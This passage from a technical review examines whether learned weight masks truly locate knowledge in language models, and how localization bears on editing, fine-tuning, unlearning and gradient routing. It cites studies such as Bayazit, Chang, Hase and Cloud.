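The decomposition only partly passes its own test. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to find a harmful combination of removals, and 25.3 when it had 160. Bushnaq and colleagues expect better training to help, but they don't consider complete robustness desirable, because a network contains many tiny interactions that normally cancel out, and a strong enough adversary can combine them into a large effect. They don't know how much robustness a faithful description needs.

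They also used the parts to compare searches with and without an adversary. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket. A search without an adversary, which switched off the unselected parts, found 14 parts that were sufficient for this prediction, but the prediction failed completely when an adversary removed the rest. For the similar prediction one step earlier, after "u", a search with an adversary kept 162 parts.

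According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the smaller selections make the computation look much simpler than it is, and much of the work that uses masks to find subnetworks probably has the same problem. Another warning sign, they say, is that selections found without an adversary often predict the right token with near certainty when the full model does not. But this also happened with a selection that had been through adversarial training. On a sentence about a princess losing her crown, the full model gave "her" a probability of 0.59, while the 150 selected parts alone gave it 1.00.

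Their experiments concern rank-one parts, so we don't know how badly single-weight masks would fail the same test. Csordás and colleagues varied their masks at random during training, but the keep-probabilities ended up near 0 or 1, and they didn't search for the most harmful combination. Bayazit and colleagues restored random subsets of the selected weights after training, which tests partial but not adversarial removal. An adversarial test could search for the smallest subset of weights that brings the facts back when restored. With about 600,000 selected weights to choose from, the search might well find such a subset for any mask, so the result would mean little without the same search on masks that select random weights.

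## Whether the selected weights are the only location, or a true one

In the two-lamp network, keeping a lamp lit and darkening it could require different weights. Two runs with the same goal can also select different weights. Suppose two weights, *u* and *v*, each connect an input directly to a lamp, and either is enough to light it.

Suppose instead that *u* and *v* are in series, with *u* running from the input to a hidden neuron and *v* from that neuron to the lamp, so the lamp needs both. In each arrangement, one of the searches in the table has two equally good answers, and which one it finds depends on the random draws in training.

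| Arrangement | Smallest mask that keeps the lamp lit | Smallest mask that darkens it |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | *u* or *v* | *u* and *v* |
| In series | *u* and *v* | *u* or *v* |

Two training runs can select different weights for the same function. If the masks were trained to keep the function, the network probably has more than one route to it. If they were trained to remove it, there may be only one route, which the two masks cut at different points.

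### Three masks for the same facts

For three of the WordNet sets, Bayazit and colleagues used three random seeds to learn masks that remove facts from the smallest GPT-2, then compared the masks. The overlaps given earlier, 3–4% for weight masks and 34–44% for neuron masks, are the number of weights in all three masks divided by the number in at least one.

Three random masks of the same size would have about 0.005% in common, so the weight masks agree far more than chance predicts. Part of the agreement arises because the masks draw disproportionately on the same attention heads, especially one in layer 7 and two in layer 12. Any two masks for the same facts also share more than all three do, and the published sizes imply an average pairwise overlap (IoU) of roughly 10%.

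However, this agreement may have little to do with the facts. Masks for three different sets of facts, trained with the same seed, had almost the same overlap, 3.6% of their weights. Runs with the same seed may share random draws, which could raise that figure, so a cleaner comparison would change both the facts and the seed.

Masks from different seeds also vary in how well they work. On the set of facts about change, one mask raised perplexity by 39 and another by 1,406.

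Bayazit and colleagues then removed different combinations of the three masks. The table shows the changes in perplexity, averaged over the three sets.

| Weights removed | Share of maskable weights | Target facts | Control facts | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask (average) | 1.2% | +379 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| In any of the three masks | 3.1% | +1,984 | +44.9 | +4.7 |
| In at least two masks | 0.5% | +4.9 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
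| In all three masks | 0.1% | +7.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |

These figures need checking. The paper prints the same numbers for combinations of masks for different facts, so one of its two tables probably contains a misprint. Its main text also gives the rise on control facts as about 30–40, which doesn't quite match these figures.

If the table is right, removing the weights that the masks share does almost nothing to suppress the facts. If every selected weight contributed equally to the suppression, removing the 0.5% that at least two masks selected should raise perplexity on the target facts by about 100. It raised perplexity by 5, while even random masks of 1.2% raised it by 24.

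The shared weights matter for language in general. Removing the 0.1% of weights shared by all three masks raised perplexity on ordinary text by 2.1, about as much as removing ten times as many random weights. Removing all the weights in a single mask raised it by only 0.4, so removing the mask's other weights must offset most of this damage. Each run therefore seems to find its own combination of weights that works as a whole.

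### Copies, cuts or noise

The shared weights do not suppress the facts nearly as well as a complete mask does. They should if the low overlap came from noise in training, with each run finding the same few weights that matter and adding many that don't. The neuron masks fit the noise explanation slightly better, since their shared neurons alone produced about a sixth of the full effect.

The model might also store each fact several times. This is compatible with low overlap between masks, as long as the masks only partly suppress the fact. A mask that completely removes a fact would have to include every copy, so successful masks should agree, but the GPT-2 masks only reduce the probability of the right word, to about a third on average. Suppose ten weights each add the same amount to a signal, and a mask only has to halve the signal. Any five weights will do, and two masks that each pick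 five at random have an overlap of about one third.

The third explanation is that there are many ways to disrupt a single computation. The model processes a fact in several stages before producing an answer, and a mask can interfere at any of them. This explanation predicts low overlap even if the model stores the fact only once.

Removing several masks together could help to show whether the model holds several copies of the knowledge or the masks cut one route at different points. With several copies, the last ones removed matter most, so the combined effect should be larger than the separate effects suggest. With one route, the combined effect should be smaller, because a blocked signal can't be blocked again. Removing one mask multiplied the average perplexity on the target facts by about 3.3. Three independent effects of this size would multiply it by about 34, but removing all three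 masks multiplied it by only about 13.

This fits the cuts explanation better than the copies explanation, but it is weak evidence. A few facts can dominate an average perplexity, and some of the increase comes from general damage, since perplexity on control facts also rose by about 60%. Bayazit and colleagues say that removing the same number of random weights would cause roughly the same rise.

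A more direct test would be to train a mask, exclude its weights from the search, and train another, repeating this until the search fails. A second mask could darken the lamp in the series network but not in the side-by-side network, where the first mask has already taken both weights. The opposite test would be to train masks to keep the facts, using several seeds. Those masks should differ if the explanation is copies and agree if it is cuts.

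The masks that Bayazit and colleagues trained to keep facts selected only 0.2% of the weights. Removing those weights raised perplexity by 154 on the target facts and by 84 on the control facts. The researchers suspect that such a subnetwork can compute the right answer alone without being responsible for it in the full model. When they combined the goal of keeping facts with their usual losses, removing the selected weights had little effect on control facts, but the masks selected 4.3% of the weights, about three times as many as with the usual losses alone.

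The main defence against the charge that the masks are arbitrary is the test described earlier, in which removing further weights at random did not bring the facts back. But we would expect the same result if the explanation were copies, cuts or noise, because random damage rarely restores an ability. The test therefore can't show that the selected weights are the only ones that would have worked.

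### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true location of knowledge learned in ordinary pretraining. Boglioni and colleagues point out that comparing localization methods doesn't solve this problem, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. The alternative is to write new information into chosen weights and check whether a method finds those weights.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, trained models to memorize 156 sentences in known weights. The sentences define things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data was collected, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model, picked a random 1% of the MLP neurons, and trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the model had memorized the sentence. Because no other weights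 changed, finding the changed weights is the same as finding the neurons.

The table compares five methods by the percentage of the chosen neurons each one found when it could select 1% of the neurons in each layer. Two of them, Hard Concrete and Slimming, learn a mask over neurons that keeps the sentence in memory while a penalty makes the mask small. Hard Concrete pushes the mask values towards 0 and 1, while Slimming leaves them soft. Integrated gradients adds up the effect of gradually increasing each neuron's activity from zero. Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time, and Activations selects neurons with strong outputs.

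| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Pythia (2.8 billion) | Pythia (6.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Zero-Out | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | – |
| Activations | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Learned masks located the chosen neurons far better than chance and generally much better than methods that score each neuron separately. But even the nearly binary masks missed 50–70% of the chosen neurons, and their overlap with the chosen set, measured as intersection over union (IoU), was about 0.17 to 0.33. When the masks could select 5% of the neurons, they found 48–87% of the chosen ones but also produced many false positives.

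Not all of the missed neurons are errors. Training may have changed some of the chosen neurons in ways that don't help produce the sentence. The model also needs pretrained neurons to produce any sentence, and a mask that preserves the memorized sentence may correctly select those instead. In other respects the test is easy, because the researchers wrote each sentence into one known set of neurons and trained until it was firmly memorized.

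The results also suggest that two masks can overlap very little even when there is only one location. If each mask independently found 30–50% of the right neurons and the two had no other neurons in common, their overlap would be about 5–14%. The estimated 10% overlap between two GPT-2 weight masks therefore doesn't prove that there are several locations. However, masks over single weights may behave differently from masks over neurons, and an imprecise search doesn't explain why the weights that the GPT-2 masks share have so little effect on the facts.

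In a newer test on single weights, Boglioni and colleagues used the models described earlier, in which training stored the details of each group of invented people in a random 5% of the maskable weights. With only 1% or 2%, the models did not memorize the details well enough. Random single weights worked about as well as whole neurons and attention heads, which suggests that training can store such information almost anywhere, given enough weights.

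They then tested unlearning methods, not learned masks. They scored each weight based on how unlearning changed it, and measured precision as the probability that a weight from the right set scores higher than a weight outside it. A value of 0.5 means the method is no better than chance at targeting the right weights. They tried several ways of scoring and kept the best result for each method.

For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the most precise ordinary method was SimNPO, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers by gradient descent. It scored 0.515, while a method given the right weights scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO looked successful judging by the model's outputs, which reproduced only 17.7% of the tokens in the addresses it was supposed to forget and all the tokens in the answers it was supposed to keep.

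A method can suppress the right information and spare the rest while changing weights almost without regard to where the information is, so what the remaining model can do may not show whether a mask has found the right weights. Keeping the other answers was relatively easy here, though, because they concerned different details, such as phone numbers. SimNPO also isn't designed to change as few weights as possible, so a sparse mask might be more precise.

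Chang and colleagues offer some reason for optimism, because their five methods ranked the same at making models forget passages from their training data as at finding known neurons. To test forgetting, they switched off the neurons each method selected. Removing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected made the larger Pythia model forget 57.7% of the tokens in the target passages on average. All the methods had difficulty erasing one passage without affecting others.

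They argue that removal is informative because switching neurons off gives a method little freedom, whereas methods that adjust weights can succeed without finding anything. The GPT-2 weight masks fall between the two, because they can only switch weights off but training chooses among 42 million of them. Their training also rewards suppression directly, while Hard Concrete trains masks to keep a passage and uses removal only as a test. Training masks with the GPT-2 losses on Boglioni and colleagues' models would show how precise the masks are.

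### Masks that build an ability

The masks for bird species showed that a mask may have created the function that its selected weights perform. Suppose five connections run side by side from an input to an output, with random weights of 0.9, −0.4, 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1. If a task needs a total weight of 0.6, a mask can keep 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1. If it needs −0.3, a mask can keep −0.4 and 0.1. Five connections allow 32 selections, and 20 allow more than a million, so some selection will usually come close to any moderate value. A large enough random network therefore contains useful subnetworks before any training.

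The image network and the speech models with random weights, both described earlier, are examples.

Masking can replace fine-tuning in pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues froze a small model that answers questions about images, then trained masks over its language component and the part connecting that component to the image encoder. The model's score on GQA, an image-question benchmark, rose from 5.7 to 59.5, compared with 58.3 after full fine-tuning. Its score on ScienceQA rose from 3.2 to 59.2, compared with 58.9. These masks were soft, but the best binary mask mentioned earlier did almost as well on GQA.

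Zhang and colleagues describe this as unlocking hidden capabilities without adding knowledge. The pretrained weights must have contained most of what the model needed, and the starting score of 5.7 may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. But the masks were trained on the same kind of examples as full fine-tuning, with the same loss. Their theoretical analysis treats masking as a restricted form of fine-tuning, in which every weight can only move towards zero. The new score shows that small changes of this kind are enough to adapt the model, but not that a subnetwork for answering questions about images was operating before the masks were trained.

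Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, make a similar claim about personality, but their masks involve no training. They run the model on a few hundred to a few thousand examples of how a certain personality would respond, and give the weight from input j to output i the score

S_ij = |w_ij| × A_j,

where A_j is the average size of input j's activity on those examples. For each output, the mask keeps a fixed number of weights with the highest scores. Suppose two weights are −0.5 and 0.8. If the average activities of their inputs are 2 and 0.5 for one personality, the scores are 1 and 0.4, and the first weight ranks higher. If they are 1 and 2 for another personality, the scores are 0.5 and 1.6, and the second weight does.

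This procedure is much less likely than gradient descent to create a new function, because it never measures how the masked model behaves. On a test of whether a 13-billion-parameter Llama model gives power-seeking answers, the mask scored 51.5%, compared with 41.0% for a written instruction and 64.0% for fine-tuning. A version that contrasts opposite personalities raised the score to as much as 56.5%.

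Ye and colleagues made masks for the personality types in the Myers–Briggs questionnaire. Masks for opposite traits, such as introversion and extraversion, differed by only 0.75–1.34% on average, so the two subnetworks share nearly all their weights. The name "personality subnetwork" therefore suggests more separation than there is. The contrasting version of the method assigns each weight to the personality for which it scores higher, and this rule creates part of the separation between those masks.

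The masks also change the model's internal signals in largely the same way. In layer 25, the signals under the masks for two similar types had a cosine similarity of 0.97, while the similarity between the unmasked model and either masked one was only about 0.44. Most of the change at that layer therefore comes from something the two masks share, perhaps the removal of so many weights. Switching between these two types also failed in practice. A mask of the same size made from neutral text would show how much of the change in behaviour comes from removing weights at all.

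### Telling finding from building

For masks that keep a function, the basic control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. In the HuBERT speech model, the pretrained network beat the random one by only 12 points on vowel recognition, and only that gap is evidence of what pretraining contributed. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix would be a stricter control than drawing new ones, because it keeps their sizes and changes only their arrangement.

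Another control keeps the trained network and changes the task. One could train a mask to make GPT-2 complete "A cafe is a" with an arbitrary word such as "ladder", and do the same for a set of invented facts. If masks produced the false answers as easily as the true ones, success on the true ones would be weak evidence that GPT-2 had stored those facts. Testing the mask on new wordings and on facts left out of its training would show whether it had only memorized its training answers.

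Masks certainly have room for that. Selecting a share p of N weights can convey up to

N × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits of information. For a mask that selects 1.4% of 42 million weights, this is about 4.5 million bits. Specifying 14 one-word answers from GPT-2's vocabulary takes only about 220. Training need not use all this capacity, but the small percentage of selected weights doesn't prevent a mask from carrying a great deal of information from its training data.

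A mask can remove facts by causing a failure that has little to do with where the knowledge is stored. A random network can't serve as a control for this because it has no facts to lose, but one could train masks on arbitrary mixtures of facts, such as two about buildings, two about fruit and two about musical instruments. If those masks were as small and as specific as masks for related facts, the search could apparently separate any set of facts from any other, and finding a mask for "location" would not mean that the model stores facts about locations together.

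Testing a mask on something its training didn't reward is useful whether the mask was trained to keep information or to remove it. The removal test by Chang and colleagues does this for masks trained to keep a passage, and CommonsenseQA does it for the GPT-2 masks.

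## Whether knowing the location helps to change a model

A mask that finds only one of several possible locations might still find a good place to intervene. Developers could edit the selected weights to correct a fact, erase them to remove it, or freeze them to protect it while the model learns something else. In each case, they would be assuming that the weights the model depends on now are also the best ones to change or freeze.

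### Where a fact shows up and where an edit works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, could complete correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method that led to ROME. Restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, they measured how much of the right answer's probability came back:

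tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised).

If the probability is 0.9 for the original prompt, 0.1 with noise and 0.5 after the restoration, the tracing effect is 0.5. The researchers then used ROME to write a false answer into the model, making separate edits to each of nine layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

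Tracing did little to show where an edit would succeed. In layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures are less striking than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning, and other editing goals, such as erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was strongest when the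 edit had to produce the right answer from a noised prompt, which is almost what tracing measures.

Their explanation is that information builds up in the residual stream layer by layer, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. The two-lamp network can show this. If *c* is 0, lamp Q gets its whole signal through *d*, so tracing would point to *d*. But setting *c* to −1 darkens Q, because the route through the hidden neuron then subtracts 1 from the 1 that *d* supplies. The edit works even though *c* carried no signal, and it leaves *d* intact. This also fits the finding that a mask can bring back the old answers in edited models.

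Causal tracing restores the activity of whole layers, so the correlations don't apply directly to weight masks. A mask trained to remove a fact is more closely related to erasing it, because the training already tests the effect of zeroing the selected weights. Two of the lessons still apply. A successful edit is not evidence that the fact was stored at the edited weights, and a mask that shows which weights a fact depends on doesn't show where to write a replacement.

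### Narrower edits

Knowing the location could still help by limiting the damage an edit does elsewhere. In *Edit Less, Achieve More*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied editing a model thousands of times in a row. They masked the updates of an existing method, AlphaEdit, to change only some of the MLP neurons. They scored each neuron by how much amplifying its output raised the probability of the answer. The mask keeps neurons that help with many of the prompts or help a lot with one.

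After ten edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the masked method succeeded 93% of the time and AlphaEdit 99%. After 2,000 edits, the masked method still succeeded 94% of the time, while AlphaEdit's success rate had fallen to 32%. The score for leaving unrelated answers alone was 0.71 with the mask and 0.06 without it.

Narrow edits accumulate less damage in this setting. But any mask makes the update smaller, and a smaller update might do less damage whichever neurons it changes. To show that the location matters, one would need to compare these neurons with an equal number chosen at random.

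### Maps that go out of date

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, made this kind of comparison for fine-tuning. They trained Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a target task and, at the same time, on general science questions whose answers the models were supposed to preserve. During training, they repeatedly searched for the circuit for the target task. The components of these circuits are whole weight matrices, such as one matrix of an attention head, so the unit is again coarser than a single weight.

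Let I(e) be the effect on the output of intervening on edge e. Their circuit distance is

CD = Σ |I_before(e) − I_after(e)|,

summed over all edges and rescaled so that tasks are comparable. They also measure circuit stability. For this they find the circuit twice, using a different random fifth of the data each time, and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of edge effects. A value near 1 means that the circuit hardly depends on the choice of examples.

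The table compares two skills with two sets of facts in Mistral-7B. The skills are induction (completing a name that appeared earlier in the text) and reversal (reversing a list). Distances are in units of 0.00001.

| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLPs | Stability, attention | Stability, MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversal | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
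| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Circuits for skills changed more than circuits for facts, and attention changed more than MLPs. Chen and colleagues conclude that skills move because they rely on attention, while facts stay in place because they rely on MLPs. In their table, the distance for MLPs is nearly twice as large for skills as for facts, although they say that skills hardly affect it. The circuits changed even on examples that the model had answered perfectly before training.

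"Moving" may be too strong for some of this. The distance increases whenever an edge's effect changes, even if training only strengthens the edges that already mattered and the circuit stays in the same place.

The practical test avoids this problem. The researchers located 800 components in the starting model, trained only those and froze the rest. They also trained 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLPs. Both versions did better than training everything, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. On arithmetic, with 500 to 4,000 components trained, accuracy was 71% to 76% for located components and 72% to 75% for random ones. The researchers report that located components did better at around 3,000 to 3,500, but by then training covered nearly 80% of the components.

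They then located the components after an ordinary fine-tuning run, went back to the starting model, and trained only those components, which clearly improved its arithmetic. Grafting regions are also found after fine-tuning, because the search needs the finished weight update, and RoBERTa could relearn most of its skill within them. Both methods therefore still require the first training run.

Locating weights before training can sometimes help. In the reinforcement learning experiments described earlier, training the weights that started with the highest Fisher information worked much better than training random weights. A weight's sensitivity may be a better guide to future training than its present role. Chen and colleagues also found that circuits moved less when gradients had helped to select the components. In one comparison, the distance was 1.27 with a gradient-based search and 1.55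 with a learned mask over edges, with almost the same accuracy (73% and 74%).

Three of the researchers have since become more sceptical of the approach. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, argue that, because of superposition, no way of dividing the weights can fully separate a task from everything else. They now protect general abilities with a loss that limits changes in the model's activity, rather than by freezing weights.

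### Removing knowledge from selected weights

If facts move less than skills, unlearning facts should be one of the better uses for a map. *WAGLE* (2024) chooses which weights to change by scoring each one, combining the gradient of a loss for forgetting with the gradient of a loss for retaining everything else. The paper compares this choice with updating all the weights, a random subset, the weights of largest magnitude, and LoRA matrices. Good results would not show that the chosen weights stored the knowledge, because a weight can also score well if changing it suppresses the unwanted answers with little effect on everything else.

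Chen and colleagues also compared located components with random ones for unlearning. The two targets were WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about hazardous biology, and induction.

| Target | Components trained | Accuracy on the target | Accuracy on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | All | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| WMDP-Bio | Random | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| WMDP-Bio | Located | 26.4% | 45.7% |
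| Induction | All | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Located | 4.5% | 36.7% |

Knowing the location helped a little with biology and hardly at all with induction, as the researchers had predicted. But the advantage for biology was only about two points, and using random components had already brought induction below 5%, which left little room for improvement.

A model with low accuracy may still hold the knowledge, as GPT-2's recovery on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning showed. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports that how robust unlearning and edits are depends strongly on how the components are chosen. The best evidence that the right location matters is still the experiment in which Boglioni and colleagues restricted unlearning to the weights that held the personal details.

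Developers of an ordinary model have no list of such weights, and reconstructing one may be hard. When Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to detect traces of the forced storage in the weights, its F1 score was 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing.

### Choosing the location before training

The alternative is to decide where knowledge should go before the model learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by masking gradients. If h is the activity of a layer and μ is a mask chosen for the current piece of text, they replace h with

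μ ⊙ h + (1 − μ) ⊙ [h]_stop.

Here "stop" blocks the gradient, as in the straight-through estimator. The two terms add up to h, so the model's predictions don't change. But the gradient passes only through entries where μ is 1, so μ determines which part of the network learns from the text.

For unlearning, they use the idea in three steps:

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the whole model from scratch. On chosen words in the unwanted texts, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, or even make it negative, so that mainly the new neurons learn.
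3. Delete the new neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on other text to repair the damage.

In a model with 28 million parameters, the unwanted texts were children's stories that mention forests or trees. Data filtering means leaving the labelled stories out and training from scratch. When the researchers had labelled only some of the unwanted stories, routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering was the most robust to retraining.

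They then trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed just 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on the virology texts (by 1.69). After a short repair and retraining on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology but only 0.03 higher on web text. Leaving the 20 routed words and word pieces out of the loss calculation hardly changed the virology result, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict them.

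Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for this spread to related material. Suppose a reserved weight *r* and a shared weight *s* both feed an output that should be 1, and the loss is (1 − *r* − *s*)². If labelled examples have already raised *r* to 0.8, the error on an unlabelled example is only 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on that example raises *s* by 0.04. If *r* were still 0, the same example would raise *s* by 0.2. The shared weight learns less because the reserved weight has already reduced the error.

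### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to mask the gradients of the weights instead of the gradients of the activity. Blocking a gradient at a neuron's activity also disturbs learning in earlier layers, and it doesn't stop the neuron's outgoing weights from learning the unwanted material. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

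| Training text | Running the model | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole model | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as wanted | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | All weights |

Training on the wanted text makes the rest of the model work without the reserved weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. In weight-mask notation, they fix m before training and use the remaining model, (1 − m) ⊙ θ, so they don't need to search for a mask afterwards.

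In their first experiment, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With 20% unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the removal, its loss on Spanish was the same as that of an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage was lower in larger models, at least between 8 and 64 million parameters.

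The measure probably understates leakage somewhat, because the method also made the model slightly worse at English, and a generally weaker model would have a higher loss on Spanish too. The researchers therefore compared the methods at equal English loss. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, masking still removed more Spanish than filtering.

The second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labelled the articles, and those about biology contained 3.7% of the tokens. The two comparison models were trained on filtered data. "Weak" filtering left out the biology articles, and "strict" filtering also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given loss on general topics, the masked model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. It needed about 5–6% more computation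 than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

To test whether the knowledge would come back, the researchers fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it matched an ordinary model's loss on biology. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal signals for the unwanted topic.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover biology | Biology tokens needed |
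|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model relearned biology about as slowly as models that had never seen the biology articles, partly because its general performance was weaker. When weakly filtered models started with the same general loss, their relearning eventually looked much like the masked model's. Both still relearned biology far more slowly than the model treated with RMU. The comparison doesn't include a weight mask trained to find biology in the finished ordinary model, which would most directly compare finding where knowledge is stored with choosing its location during training.

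### Larger models and smaller targets

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module of neurons for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, so that developers can switch it on for trusted users. To measure how much of a removed subject an 800-million-parameter model retained, they checked how far through training an ordinary model reached the same loss on that subject. When only half the data was labelled, the ordinary model matched the modular model 60% of the way through training and the filtered model 85% of the way through. With full labels, adding LoRA matrices to a filtered model worked about as well as the modules, so keeping sensitive data away from the shared weights seems to matter more than where in the network it goes.

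The researchers also applied an unlearning method to a finished model, but fine-tuning on 512 passages mostly reversed the unlearning. They don't know how instruction tuning would affect the separation between modules. Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used it in production models.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, chose much smaller targets. They trained a model with a billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and gave every article its own mask. Each MLP layer has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. A random number generator seeded with the article's title picks 100 neurons from the pool, and two articles have only 1.25 of these in common on average. The 500 always-active neurons receive updates from every article,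 and these updates interfere with one another, so the article's own neurons learn its unique facts first.

Switching off an article's neurons sharply reduced the model's recall of facts that appeared only in that article, but the model could still recall facts that also appeared elsewhere. The result was close to retraining without the article. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, fine-tuning reversed ordinary gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps, but the model with neurons switched off resisted the same fine-tuning.

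These locations are random, so they don't show where a network would store a fact without this intervention. They are useful because the developers chose them and trained the rest of the model to work without them. This can't be done for a model that already exists. The approach also can't cleanly separate abilities that depend on the same knowledge, such as developing vaccines and developing biological weapons.
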